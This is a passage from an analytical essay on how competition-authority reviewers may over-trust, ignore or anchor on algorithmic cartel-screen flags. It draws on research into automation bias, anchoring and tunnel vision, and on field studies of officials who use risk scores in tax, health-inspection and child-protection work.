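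Whether paperwork leads reviewers to accept or drop flags depends on the authority's procedures. Opening an investigation also requires stated grounds, and De Cooman doubts that a screen's output alone could justify a dawn raid in the EU. If a reviewer can close a flag with one click but must write a memo to pursue it, her dislike of paperwork will lead her to drop flags. De Cooman's asymmetry should be strongest at an authority that makes staff justify every flag they discard. Such a rule gives staff a reason to agree with the software, even though it may look like a safeguard against missing cartels.

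He adds that officials may follow a recommendation for fear of making a mistake, because an AI system is statistically right more often than it is wrong. For a cartel screen, this reasoning confuses overall accuracy with the share of flags that are right. In the example, an official who knew nothing else and rejected every flag would usually be right. Officials may still feel this fear, because an official who overrules a correct flag leaves a record of her mistake, while one who accepts a wrong flag can blame the software.

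### How each error would affect a cartel case

Suppose five road builders all buy bitumen from the same refinery and use similar machines. Their costs are nearly equal, so their honest bids are close together and a screen flags the tender. The reviewer has an hour, sees the narrow spread and forwards the file. This commission error does little harm until the next official reads that the screen flagged the tender and that a desk review confirmed the suspicion. This looks like two pieces of evidence, but the reviewer checked nothing new, so the probability of collusion is still 10%. Each later official who relies on the previous one can repeat the mistake, until the authority opens a case based only on the original flag.

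An omission error is harder to picture because nothing happens. A municipal buyer might complain to the authority that the same three firms seem to take turns winning its contracts. If such a complaint is 20 times as likely with a cartel as without one, it alone raises the probability of collusion from the 2% base rate to 29%. The reviewer then looks up the tender and finds that the screen did not flag it.

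If the screen detects this kind of cartel as well as any other, and its result is independent of the complaint, the absence of a flag is evidence of innocence. It lowers the probability of a cartel to about 7%, which is still above the 5% threshold for a desk check in the earlier example. A reviewer who closes the matter because there was no flag has made an omission error, even though the screen worked as designed.

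The error is worse if the screen can't detect this kind of cartel. For a cartel like the one in Ohio school milk, which models trained abroad failed to detect, the absence of a flag may carry no information, and the probability should then stay at 29%. The same is true of a market that the screen doesn't cover, such as sales to private firms if the screen uses only data from public tenders. On a map of flagged markets, that market could look the same as one that the authority screened and didn't flag.

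In the flight experiment, researchers could count the missed events because they had planted them. An authority has no list of all the cartels that exist, so it can't count its omission errors.

### When staff ignore flags

Staff can also trust a screen too little. After many false alarms, people start to ignore the true ones, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) distinguishes compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) from reliance (carrying on as normal when it doesn't). More false alarms reduce compliance, and more misses reduce reliance.

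This suggests that a reviewer using a cartel screen could make both mistakes at once. In the example, nine out of ten flags are wrong, while 99.6% of unflagged tenders are honest, so she will learn from experience to take flags lightly and to feel safe about everything else. She will also see far more of the screen's false alarms than of its misses, because flagged tenders get checked and hardly anyone checks the rest. However, other laboratory work found that frequent false alarms can reduce reliance as well. A reviewer who has lost faith in the screen altogether may go back to looking for cartels herself.

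Some scepticism is justified when only 10% of flags are right, but a reviewer's own experience is a poor guide to how much. Even if she learned the truth about every flag, she would have a one-in-three chance of seeing ten wrong flags in a row and an 11% chance of seeing twenty. After twenty wrong flags, most people would conclude that the screen was useless, although each new flag would still be five times as likely to involve a cartel as a tender picked at random.

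*The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), on air traffic control, raises the possibility that controllers will disregard all warnings that share a sound if one of them is often false. A competition authority could create the same problem by showing flags from a weak screen and a strong one in the same list and format. If a flag for shared file metadata in two rivals' bids appears among hundreds of flags for narrow bid spreads, staff may not give it the quick look it deserves.

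False alarms do not always produce a cry-wolf effect. In laboratory experiments, people ignored far fewer alarms when they could check whether each one was valid, even if checking took some effort, though their other workload also made a difference. Air traffic controllers who received many false warnings of aircraft on conflicting paths showed no sign of the effect, and often changed an aircraft's course before the warning came. Controllers watch the traffic themselves and can form their own view of it. A reviewer who already knows the road-building industry may be in a similar position, unlike one who first learns of the firms from a flag.

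Algorithm aversion is a related failure that can be triggered by far fewer mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to choose between human forecasts and those of a statistical model. People who had watched the model forecast, and so had seen it make errors, chose it less often than people who had not, even if they had also seen it beat a human. A competition authority is most likely to experience this after a raid that finds nothing, because the failure would be embarrassing and all the staff would know about it.

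### Which failure to expect

Heavy workload can lead reviewers to accept wrong flags or ignore correct ones. A reviewer with no time to check a flag will accept it if most earlier flags were right and ignore it if most were wrong. The more likely error therefore depends on the share of flags that are correct. An authority that screens every public tender in a country should worry more about fatigue leading reviewers to ignore correct flags. One that screens a few markets it already suspects, where perhaps 80 or 90% of flags are right, should worry more about reviewers accepting wrong flags without checking them.

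Bengio and colleagues report that people's first interactions with a system strongly shape how they use it later. If an authority introduces a screen by demonstrating it on past cartels, where it performs well, staff may begin by trusting it too much. They could then come to trust it too little when the first hundred live flags are mostly wrong. Trust also depends on a person's role, because the official who clears the queue sees every false alarm, while a director sees only the few flags that reach her desk and has less reason to doubt them. I expect the official to be too sceptical and the director too trusting, though nobody has measured either.

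Improving a tool can shift people from one failure to the other. *Generative AI Use by Competition Authorities*, by OECD competition expert May (2026), suggests that as generative AI presents false statements as fact less often, users may think about them less and take less care. The overall risk could therefore rise, though the paper does not measure this effect.

A more accurate tool can leave more errors unnoticed if staff check its output less carefully. Suppose a tool that summarises tender files gets 10% of its statements wrong and staff catch 80% of the errors, so 2% of all statements are wrong and unnoticed. A better tool gets only 4% wrong, but staff relax and catch just 40% of the errors, so 2.4% of all statements are wrong and unnoticed. Staff have to become much less vigilant before the better tool does more harm, and in the flight experiment the aid improved overall performance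 despite the errors it caused.

Errors by generative AI are also harder to notice than bad flags. A reviewer knows that a flag is only a suspicion, but an AI-generated summary may state as fact that two firms share a director. May points out that fabricated information looks identical to accurate information. Fabricated information could also enter the authority's internal databases, where a reviewer who later found it would have no reason to suspect that a machine had made it up.

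## Anchoring and confirmation bias after a flag

A flag can distort an investigation even when the reviewer opens every file and does not especially trust the software. Her own estimate of the probability of collusion may move towards the score. The flag also gives her a theory of the case, and that theory can influence which documents she requests, how she reads them and when she stops looking.

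### The pull of a first number

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune that stopped at either 10 or 65. They asked people whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of United Nations members, and then asked for a best estimate. The median estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. Tversky and Kahneman called this anchoring. In their account, people start from the number in front of them and adjust too little.

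Unlike automation bias, anchoring can affect people who know that the number is worthless, as when a number from a wheel of fortune shifts their estimates about the UN. Suppose a manager tells a reviewer that last week's scores are meaningless because they came from a faulty data feed. The reviewer should then stop relying on them, but if she has already seen a 0.9 beside a tender, her own estimate may still be higher than if she had seen a 0.2. De Cooman describes automation bias as a digital update of anchoring, confirmation bias and search satisfaction. This blurs a practical difference, because better information about a screen can correct misplaced trust without removing an anchor.

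Anchoring in this sense requires a number, and a flag without a score doesn't supply one. De Cooman uses the word more loosely, for any decision that officials make too early on limited information. The experiments below are direct evidence only about anchoring on numbers. A cartel case involves many numbers, starting with the model's score and later including the length of the cartel, the overcharge and the fine.

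### Two measures and what they leave open

The anchoring index is the gap between two groups' median estimates divided by the gap between the different anchors they saw. In the wheel of fortune experiment, this is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means the medians were as far apart as the anchors.

Weight of advice follows one person, who gives an estimate before and after seeing some advice:

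weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

If a reviewer reads a file and puts the chance of a cartel at 20%, then raises her estimate to 50% after seeing a score of 0.8, her weight of advice is 0.5, because she has moved 30 of the 60 percentage points between her first estimate and the score.

Neither measure proves bias if the advice is informative, since a sensible person should then move towards it. In the earlier example with a base rate of 2%, a score of 0.7 corresponded to a probability of about 4% and a score of 0.9 to about 15%. If one group of perfect reviewers saw the lower score and another saw the higher, their estimates would differ by 11 points and the scores by 20, giving an anchoring index of 0.55. That is higher than the index for the wheel of fortune, even though these reviewers made no mistake. A perfect reviewer who moved from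 2% to 15% after seeing the score of 0.9 would have a weight of advice of only 0.15. To find bias, a researcher has to compare each result with the value that correct reasoning would give, and for a real screen that value is uncertain.

Weight of advice also requires an estimate made before the advice was given. An authority rarely has one, because the flag is usually why staff opened the file.

A random anchor avoids these difficulties, as the correct index is then zero and any pull is an error.

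### Judges and dice

German judges have taken part in several experiments of this kind. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes one in which a computer science student played the prosecutor. For the same crime, judges who considered a demand of 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than judges who considered one of 12 months. The index, calculated from averages instead of medians, is again about 0.36. The judges may, however, have taken the student's demand as a hint about what was reasonable.

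Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), in *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, therefore made the sentencing demand visibly random. As Englich (2006) recounts in *Blind or Biased?*, judges and prosecutors with an average of thirteen years' experience read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They then saw a demand for either three or nine months on probation and were told that the number was randomly generated. Those who saw the nine-month demand gave longer sentences. In case some had not believed this, the researchers repeated the experiment with junior lawyers, who threw the dice themselves and wrote the result on their questionnaires. The dice were loaded to give the same two demands. Most of the junior lawyers (79%) said that the number was irrelevant to their decision, but it still influenced their sentences.

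*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) lists large effects from small samples, with d = 0.71 for the 39 participants who received the announced random number and 0.80 for the 52 who threw dice. (Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations.) In a related study, a spectator in the courtroom shouted either "Give him five years in jail!" or "Set him free!" The effect size was 0.92 in one comparison from that study and only 0.16 in the other, so the strength of the effect varies.

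Bystranowski and colleagues pooled 29 studies of legal decisions with 8,549 participants, about a quarter of them legal professionals or law students. The average effect (d) was 0.91 when a high anchor was compared with a low one, and 0.58 when an anchor was compared with no anchor. Studies that find an effect are easier to publish, and correcting for this lowered the averages to 0.62 and 0.40. An effect of 0.62 is still considerable. If judgements follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the high anchor gave a higher figure than about 73% of those who saw the low one.

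Expertise did little to reduce anchoring. In the high-versus-low comparisons, the average effect was 0.84 for professionals and 0.94 for laypeople, a difference that could be due to chance. Englich adds that experienced judges gave sentences as biased as those of junior lawyers, and differed only in feeling much more certain of them. A senior cartel investigator who was similarly biased and confident might persuade colleagues to share the biased judgment.

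The claim that even a worthless number shifts people's estimates is less secure than these experiments suggest. Schley and Weingarten's *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* analysed 2,601 effect sizes from all fields. The overall effect was large (0.825 on a scale similar to d) and remained large after correction for publication bias, but the effects of random numbers were smaller or absent. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, likewise found that anchors had less effect when they were less informative about the answer. People seem to discount useless numbers, though often not completely.

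The same experiment found stronger anchoring when people had other mental work to do and when the anchor was more extreme, while financial incentives made little or no difference. A busy reviewer who sees a score of 0.97 may therefore be more prone to anchoring than a rested one who sees 0.6, and reminding her of the stakes may not help. People who felt they knew more about the subject were less affected, which fits poorly with the results for judges. This is possibly because there is no correct sentence for a judge to know, whereas the probability that a tender was rigged has a correct value, at least in principle. A reviewer who knows the asphalt trade may have a firm view of her own to compare with the score.

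Court records also show judges following prosecutors' requests, but this may not be anchoring, because prosecutors know their cases and judges have good reason to listen to them. Similarly, if a study found that officials' decisions tracked a screen's scores, the officials might have had good reason to rely on those scores.

### Whether an anchor changes beliefs

How much a score matters beyond the number a reviewer writes down depends on why anchors work, and psychologists disagree about this.

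According to selective accessibility theory, people first consider whether the anchor might be right. This brings to mind facts that fit it, and those facts then influence the final answer. The fourth study in *Playing dice* supports this, because participants who saw a high demand had incriminating arguments more readily in mind than those who saw a low one. If the theory is correct, a score of 0.9 could make a reviewer think of reasons for suspicion before she has read any emails, and anchoring would then lead to confirmation bias.

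According to scale distortion theory, an anchor changes the number people use to express a belief but not the belief itself. If so, an anchored reviewer might write "60%" instead of "40%" but still read the emails the same way. This would do little harm unless the authority used a numerical threshold for opening cases.

Studies of damages claims give some support both to selective accessibility and to the original idea that people adjust too little. Bystranowski and colleagues cite evidence that a larger claim raises the award without changing how severe people think the injury was. Englich cites evidence that a larger claim also raises the judged probability that the defendant caused the injury, which is closer to the question of whether a cartel existed. The metastudy fits selective accessibility less well than it fits the original idea. The dice experiments are therefore not a safe basis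 for concluding that a score changes how officials read evidence. That concern rests mainly on confirmation bias, which can occur without a number.

### How a theory shapes the file

In the earlier example of 10,000 tenders, a flagged tender has a 10% chance of involving collusion. Suppose the reviewer decides to take the flag seriously. The numbers that follow are invented.

The reviewer first chooses what evidence to request. If she has a cartel in mind, she will probably think of phone records, because cartel members have to communicate. Suppose the bidders' sales managers spoke in the week before the tender in 90% of cartel cases, but also in 75% of honest ones, since local builders hire each other as subcontractors. Finding such calls raises the probability of a cartel only from 10% to 12%. She could instead request the dated worksheets that show how each firm calculated its bid. A cover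 bid needs no real calculation, so suppose complete worksheets exist in half of honest cases but only a tenth of cartel cases. If she finds them, the probability falls to about 2%, and if she doesn't, it rises to about 17%.

Reviewers can look for evidence that a cartel would leave without being biased, but they make a mistake if they ignore how often honest firms would leave the same evidence. A reviewer who makes this mistake can build a thick file of calls, trade association dinners and shared subcontractors that hardly distinguishes the flagged market from an honest one.

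The reviewer then has to interpret the documents she receives. Suppose a manager at one firm has written to a manager at another, "Let's stick to what we agreed for the northern lots." The firms may have divided up the market, or they may be planning a lawful joint bid. If the other evidence points to a cartel, she can reasonably think the first reading more likely. But she cannot then count the email as further evidence of a cartel, because she relied on her existing suspicion to read it that way. If lawful bidding partners would write such a sentence as often as cartel members, the email should not change her estimate of the probability of a cartel.

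Investigators who read old emails also risk hindsight bias. Bourtin's *Fighting Hindsight Bias in White-Collar Investigations* describes this as the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an outcome was once one knows that it happened, and argues that it matters most in white-collar cases. A manager who wrote in January that prices "should hold up this year" may have been guessing, but an investigator who knows that prices did hold up can easily take the sentence as proof that the manager knew of a plan.

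The file will also mislead if the reviewer stops searching only when she finds something incriminating. Suppose she has five independent checks available, each positive for 80% of rigged tenders and 20% of honest ones, and she continues until one is positive. She will find something against almost every rigged tender, but also against 67% of the honest ones. Among the 1,640 flagged tenders, that is about 170 rigged and 988 honest, so a tender with a positive check has about a 15% chance of being rigged. If her note is accurate but mentions only the positive check, a colleague will treat it as a single test and estimate the chance at 32%.

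### Effort and tunnel vision

As an investigation goes on, the people running it acquire a stake in the theory. De Cooman describes several pressures that together can produce tunnel vision, in which a team settles on one conclusion and filters all later evidence through it. Diagnostic momentum, a term from medicine, means continuing what someone else began without weighing new information, especially if that person is more senior. Commitment bias is reluctance to contradict one's earlier decisions after investing work and reputation in them. People also tend to avoid information that conflicts with what they have already decided, because the conflict is uncomfortable.

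Suppose a team has worked on a market for two years when new cost data reduce the probability of a cartel to 30%. If a raid is worthwhile only above 50%, the team should not go ahead, since doing so can't recover the two years. But dropping the case means explaining how the team used that time, and continuing lets it postpone the explanation. Career incentives may also encourage the team to continue. De Cooman quotes the competition lawyer Ian Forrester as saying that "promotions flow from taking decisions, and not from not taking decisions".

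A team that persists with a case after two years may be right to distrust new data that contradicts it, because the team knows the market better than anyone else at the authority. Outsiders can find it hard to distinguish justified confidence from tunnel vision.

All this is plausible, but De Cooman draws it from general psychology, medicine, criminal justice and the writings of competition lawyers, and includes no measurements of how cartel teams read evidence.

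### When the investigator also decides

The longest-running version of this argument concerns combining investigation and judgment in one authority, rather than software. The European Commission investigates suspected cartels, brings the charges and rules on whether the firms broke the law, whereas the US Department of Justice has to persuade a federal court. Wouter Wils (2004), in *The Combination of the Investigative and Prosecutorial Function and the Adjudicative Function*, compared the two systems for accuracy and cost, and asked whether the Commission's system creates a risk of prosecutorial bias.

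Wils's argument, much of which De Cooman repeats, has three parts. Officials who opened a case because they suspected an infringement will tend to read the evidence in that light. After a long investigation, they will want to justify the effort and will come to regard the case as their own, so they often seem to disregard the firms' arguments. The authority as a whole also has an interest in showing a high level of enforcement. Prosecutors in a divided system may have the same inclinations, but the person who rules on the case has put no effort into building it. A prosecutor who expects to face a sceptical judge also has a reason to look for weak points early.

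Slater, Thomas and Waelbroeck (2008) take the criticism further in *Competition law proceedings before the European Commission*. They cite an OECD review's warning that combining the functions may "dampen internal critique", and they argue that when fines approach a billion euros, an independent tribunal should make the decision or at least fully review it. Two of the three worked at the law firm Ashurst, and Wils has worked for the Commission, so both sides of this debate include people close to the parties.

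One reply is that the Commission already has internal critics, since colleagues can peer review a case to give it a "fresh pair of eyes" (European Commission factsheet, 2021). This addresses the right problem because those colleagues did not build the case. But the Commission generally doesn't share the resulting documents with the firms or other outsiders, so they cannot tell how often a review has changed or stopped a case.

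Another reply, which Wils himself later made in *The Compatibility with Fundamental Rights of the EU Antitrust Enforcement System*, is that the case law of the European Court of Human Rights gives no grounds for abandoning the combined system. This is consistent with his earlier article, because a system can be lawful and still produce biased decisions. Prosecuting every case before a court might also be slower or more expensive, a question covered in a chapter of the 2004 article.

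Wils's argument applies only partly to cartel flags, a problem neither side needed to discuss in 2004. Separating investigation from adjudication protects the final ruling, but a flag has most of its influence long before that. An American investigator who reads a score of 0.9 and asks for the phone records is therefore in much the same position as a European one.

### Whether software makes reviewers less biased

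Some scholars instead conclude from the same psychology that authorities should rely less on human judgment. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, argues that algorithms can counteract or even eliminate cognitive biases because they use statistical predictors instead of mental shortcuts. In a 2023 lecture, published on the Blog of the APA as *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms*, he adds that these biases can strongly affect even people whose job is to avoid them.

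Algorithms also remove noise, which is unwanted variation between judgements that should be the same. A finished model gives the same bids the same score every time, whereas one official may open a case that another would drop, and the same official may decide differently when tired. The order of files can also matter. De Cooman cites research on asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires, who leaned towards the opposite of their previous decision. A reviewer might similarly reject a flag just because they had forwarded the previous three.

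Andreas von Bonin and Sharon Malhi (2020) apply the idea to competition law. As De Cooman reports, they suggest that AI could help Commission officials open the right investigations and drop the others. Sargeant and Groza (2023), in *Unleashing the Power of Algorithms in Antitrust Enforcement*, see competition law as especially suitable for it. Much of their case concerns discrimination, which they consider less of a danger when the targets are firms. Anchoring affects the official whoever the target is, so this argument doesn't address it. Their other points are more relevant. An authority can audit one algorithm more easily than hundreds of officials, and to set a threshold it has to state how it weighs false alarms against missed cartels. An authority can run an algorithm on 500 old tenders and count its errors, which it can't do with an investigator's hunch.

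These advantages help in choosing which of 10,000 tenders to examine. They do not necessarily carry over to the decision about a flagged tender, because a person still makes that decision. Sargeant and Groza expect algorithms to narrow officials' discretion, but a screen that only recommends leaves that discretion intact and gives officials a number to anchor on.

Seeing the score could reduce noise while increasing bias. Suppose the correct probability for a tender is 15%, and three reviewers who haven't seen its score put it at 5%, 10% and 30%. Their average is correct. They then see a score of 0.9 and each moves halfway towards it, to 47.5%, 50% and 60%. The range of their answers has halved, from 25 points to 12.5, but the average has risen to 52.5%. An authority that checked only whether its reviewers agreed would conclude that the software had improved their judgement.

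Mattiuzzo and Machado report in *Algorithmic Governance in Computational Antitrust* that Von Bonin and Malhi warn of "enforcement bias", meaning excessive enforcement in industries or practices for which data are readily available. Even a perfect review of every flag would not prevent this bias.

Defenders of algorithms have a stronger argument when they compare screens with the alternatives. Mattiuzzo and Machado note that most competition cases start with a complaint, a leniency application or a third-party submission, and any of these can also act as an anchor or suggest a theory. A complaint may come from a firm that lost the contract and has a motive to blame a cartel. It may name the culprits and claim that prices are 30% too high, which gives the reviewer both a theory and an anchor. A leniency applicant usually knows what happened, but has an interest in how the authority sees the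 applicant's role and those of its rivals. A screen's score is not designed to persuade the authority or serve a firm's interests.

A flag leaves more for the reviewer to fill in than a leniency statement does. A leniency statement describes meetings that investigators can check against diaries and phone records, which can show that the statement is false. A flag with a score of 0.9 describes no events, so the reviewer has to imagine the meetings herself, and she may find it harder to abandon a story she made up than one she heard from a stranger.

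Officials should respond more to stronger evidence, so the source that moves them most is not necessarily the one that biases them most. In the earlier examples, a buyer's complaint raised the probability of a cartel to 29% and a flag raised it to 10%. A fair test would give officials the same tender file with a flag, with an equally strong complaint, or with neither, and compare their estimates and the documents they asked for. Sunstein's argument gives authorities a good reason to let software choose which tenders to examine, but without such a test it does not establish that the people who examine them will be less biased.

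## Evidence from officials who work with risk scores

Without a test on competition staff, the closest evidence comes from other officials who use a score to decide which cases to pursue. Tax inspectors do the work most like cartel triage because they look for wrongdoing that firms try to hide, have time for only a few of the possible cases, and can start a review at a desk before the firm knows about it. Restaurant inspectors and child-protection staff do less similar work, and judges' work is less similar still. The size of an effect in one of these jobs may not apply to cartel work, but the reasons for it sometimes do.

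### Tax audits in Senegal

Until 2017, tax inspectors in Senegal chose all the firms they audited. From 2018, the tax administration used a risk score to choose about half of the audits in the tax centres that took part in an experiment. *How to Target Enforcement at Scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022) explains that some of the score's indicators compared a firm's tax declarations with information from other sources, such as customs records and payments from state bodies. Others identified firms whose declarations were unusual compared with those of similar firms. The researchers chose a simple formula over machine learning, partly so that inspectors could understand it.

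The experiment covered two kinds of audit. In a desk audit, one inspector checks a firm's returns from the office, and the firm learns of it only if the inspector asks for information. In a full audit, a team visits the firm's premises and may collect information for several weeks. For full audits, each tax unit chose half of the cases, and the other half were selected using the score. For desk audits, each inspector chose 45% of the cases, another 45% were selected using the score, and the remaining 10% were drawn by lottery.

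Inspectors did not carry out many of the audits the score selected. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the score's audits were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than those the inspectors had chosen, and detected 47% less evasion. They were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption. A World Bank team has confirmed that the published code reproduces the results (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026, *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats*). But the estimates have changed substantially between versions, so their direction is more certain than their size. In an earlier abstract, Bachas and colleagues reported that the score's audits detected 89% less evasion, and the 2022 analysis found that inspectors were only 4 percentage points less likely to start the score's cases.

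Inspectors may have been right to skip the score's cases, since their own uncovered more evasion. But differences in effort and firm size could also have produced a similar gap. The experiment left pay and promotion unchanged, so inspectors were free to work less hard on cases they had not chosen, which would have led them to find less evasion. Inspectors also preferred large firms. In the 2022 analysis, their picks had 50 to 80% more revenue on average. If all firms evaded the same share of their revenue, the smaller firms selected by the score would have evaded 33 to 44% less money, even if the score was just as good at finding evaders.

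The first problem would also affect a cartel screen. Suppose an investigator doubts a flag, spends two days on it instead of two weeks, and finds nothing. The authority records a false alarm, and the investigator trusts the next flag less. A low success rate among flags that staff doubt is therefore weak evidence against the screen.

In the 2022 analysis, the inspectors' reluctance was stronger for full audits than for desk audits. Competition officials might likewise be willing to check a flag at their desks but unwilling to build a full investigation on it. The score was better than inspectors at uncovering evasion among taxpayers with customs or payment records, who made up only about 28% of the total, and worse among the rest. When the researchers gave inspectors the main risks behind a case along with the data, inspectors were more likely to start the audit but did not recover significantly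 more.

Bachas and colleagues say better software would have helped only moderately, and attribute the results to the inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data. The IGC, a research centre for development economics, describes machine-learning inspections in an Indian state that accurately identified "ghost" firms but did not necessarily increase enforcement. The models had learned from proxies that did not always match violations the state could act on. Bid patterns are a similar proxy, since a narrow spread of bids is not itself an offence.

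### Restaurant inspectors who preferred their own lists

In early 2016, a large American city tested whether software could help its health inspectors decide which restaurants to visit. Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2022), in *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, compared three rankings. Inspectors ranked the restaurants in their own area. A simple algorithm ranked them by their average number of past violations, and a more complex one added data from the review site Yelp. The city then merged the top picks from all three rankings into one randomly ordered list for each inspector and asked inspectors to work down it.

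Inspectors visited 58% of the restaurants that only they had ranked in the top 20, but 29% of those picked only by the simple algorithm and 27% of those picked only by the complex one. Yet the algorithms' picks had worse violations. The inspectors' picks averaged 6.8 points on a scale that gives one point for standing water and five for poor refrigeration, and the algorithms' picks averaged about 5 points more. The simple algorithm did about as well as the complex one.

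The inspectors said the software had ignored travelling distance, but an algorithm's pick was often closer than the restaurant they visited next. They also did not clearly favour overdue inspections or more serious violations. They seem to have relied on rules of thumb, such as a belief that older businesses have more violations. The restaurants they prioritised were 7.3 years old on average, compared with 3.2 and 1.7 years for the two algorithms' picks. Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024) conclude in the published version, *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*, that inspectors overrode the software partly to serve other goals of the organisation, but without improving outcomes.

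Distrust of algorithms is unlikely to explain this. The inspectors knew that the city's data team had added restaurants to their lists, but the city did not tell them that an algorithm had chosen these. They may instead have preferred their own judgement. The comparison is also incomplete, because nobody knows how clean the unvisited restaurants were. If inspectors correctly guessed which of the algorithms' picks were clean and skipped those, the figures overstate what the software could have achieved. Glaeser and colleagues looked for signs that inspectors had visited only the algorithms' strongest picks and found none, which makes such skipping less likely but does not rule it out.

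Officials in both Senegal and the American city skipped many of the software's cases, but they chose better than the software in Senegal and worse in the city. A competition authority therefore could not tell whether its staff or its software chose better just from how often staff dropped flags.

### Two experiments on what officials know

Two other experiments show that the value of officials' discretion depends heavily on whether they know something useful that the software lacks. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, studied Peru's environmental enforcement agency, which had to distribute cases among its legal analysts before the deadlines ran out. The study covered 1,405 cases and 95 analysts. An algorithm assigned cases to some analysts, and managers assigned them to the others. Analysts completed about 40% of cases on time when managers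 assigned them, and the share was about 5 percentage points lower when the algorithm did. Fines and appeals did not differ. Managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts, and the algorithm ended that pattern.

This experiment is relevant to how an authority distributes flags among its staff before they review them. Software that divides 1,640 flags equally may give an asphalt tender to someone who has only worked on pharmaceuticals, while a manager would know who understands road building. The experiment has no direct bearing on automation bias, because nobody in it had to judge whether a flag was right.

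The World Bank describes an experiment in which Senegal's finance ministry tested ways to value property for tax, with 268 officials in 96 neighbourhoods of Dakar. In half of the neighbourhoods, officials valued the properties themselves. In the rest, they recorded 18 visible features, such as balconies, and an algorithm calculated the value. The researchers also tested a purely rule-based valuation that used only location and built area. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) found in *Discretion versus algorithms* that this rule did better than the methods that used officials' input. They attribute the gap to officials' limited knowledge rather than to collusion with owners.

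The Dakar result looks like the opposite of the tax-audit result from the same country, but the tasks were different. Location and size predict much of a house's value, and owners cannot hide either. Evasion leaves fewer traces in the data, and inspectors can learn about a firm in other ways. Detecting cartels is more like detecting evasion, since cartel members try to make their bids look ordinary. An experienced reviewer can therefore improve on a screen's results if she knows the market and doesn't just reread the same bids.

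### A hotline where some of the scores were wrong

Staff at the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, based on administrative records about the family. The tool labelled a report a mandatory investigation if a child's risk of later being removed from home scored 18 or more, and staff then needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

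The county later discovered that a technical fault had been feeding the tool some wrong data. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to study how staff responded to wrong scores, which an experimenter could not ethically have shown them. They recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and compared staff decisions with both the score shown and the score the tool should have shown.

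Staff took the tool into account but did not always follow it. They investigated 58% of the reports whose correct score called for a mandatory investigation before the tool was introduced and 71% afterwards, while the overall investigation rate stayed at around 45%. They investigated 66% of all the reports that the tool labelled mandatory, and 57% of those that received the label because of the fault.

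This is encouraging, but the gap is small. Staff refused 43% of the wrong labels even though a supervisor had to approve every refusal. The 57% acceptance rate doesn't measure how much the label influenced them, because the correct scores for many of these reports were probably high too, and staff might have investigated them anyway. Measuring the commission errors would require similar reports without the label.

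Staff were better at noticing when a score was too low than when it was too high. Among reports that showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. After a visit, social workers opened a case or offered services in more than half of the underestimated reports and in only 15% of the others, so the staff's concern seems justified. When the score was too high, staff clearly corrected for it only among the highest scores.

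De Cooman expects officials to follow recommendations because rejecting them takes more work. The rule in Allegheny did make rejection more work, but staff still rejected a third of the mandatory labels. The rise from 58% to 71% may be partly due to the extra paperwork, but the score and the rule were introduced together, so their effects cannot be separated.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff did so well because they had heard the caller, could open the original records, and had learned the job before the tool existed. They suggest it also helped that the tool didn't explain its scores, since an explanation might have tempted staff to stop reading the records. A competition authority could meet most of these conditions, but a flag from a routine screen has no caller.

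The comparison is also a narrow test of judgement, because a score counted as "wrong" if it differed from what the model would have calculated with correct data. Staff who read the correct records would naturally come closer to the correct score. In a cartel case, the equivalent would be a typing error that turned a bid of 120 thousand francs into 102 thousand, which a reviewer would discover as soon as she opened the tender. Most false flags are harder to detect, because the bids are accurate and the screen works as designed, but the firms are honest. The Allegheny data provide little evidence of how well staff recognise such errors.

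### A trial that measured harm to children

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, avoided this problem by looking at what happened to the children. A Colorado county used a tool related to Allegheny's. Teams of about five social workers met on weekday mornings and decided within minutes which reports to investigate. In a randomised trial (N = 4,681), the teams could consult the score for some families but not for others. They chose to consult it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

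Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams investigated no more families than before, so they must have made better choices about which families to investigate. They shifted their attention towards children at greater risk of harm, but not by following the score, since they investigated children with high scores no more often than they would have without it. The improvement was concentrated in complicated reports.

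Their meeting notes suggest an explanation. The score summarised the family's history, which the teams otherwise had to look up, so they may have had more time to discuss recent changes. The score also predicted how likely a child was to enter foster care, while the teams had to decide whether another investigation would help. A family the agency already knew well might score 19 but gain little from another visit.

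Grimon and Mills estimate from simulations that the teams with the score made better decisions than the score alone would have. They could not test this directly because letting the tool decide would have been illegal and impractical. Their study is still the strongest evidence that officials can use a score well, because hospital records do not depend on whether anyone agreed with the software. If the researchers had counted only how often staff followed high scores, they would have concluded that the tool had no effect.

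A cartel reviewer could use a screen in much the same way. A flag with a summary of who had bid against whom over ten years would save her days of searching. She could spend that time finding out why two firms stopped bidding last spring. The benefit would come mostly from the time saved, and it would disappear if the authority responded by giving her five times as many flags.

### Judges and the direction of overrides

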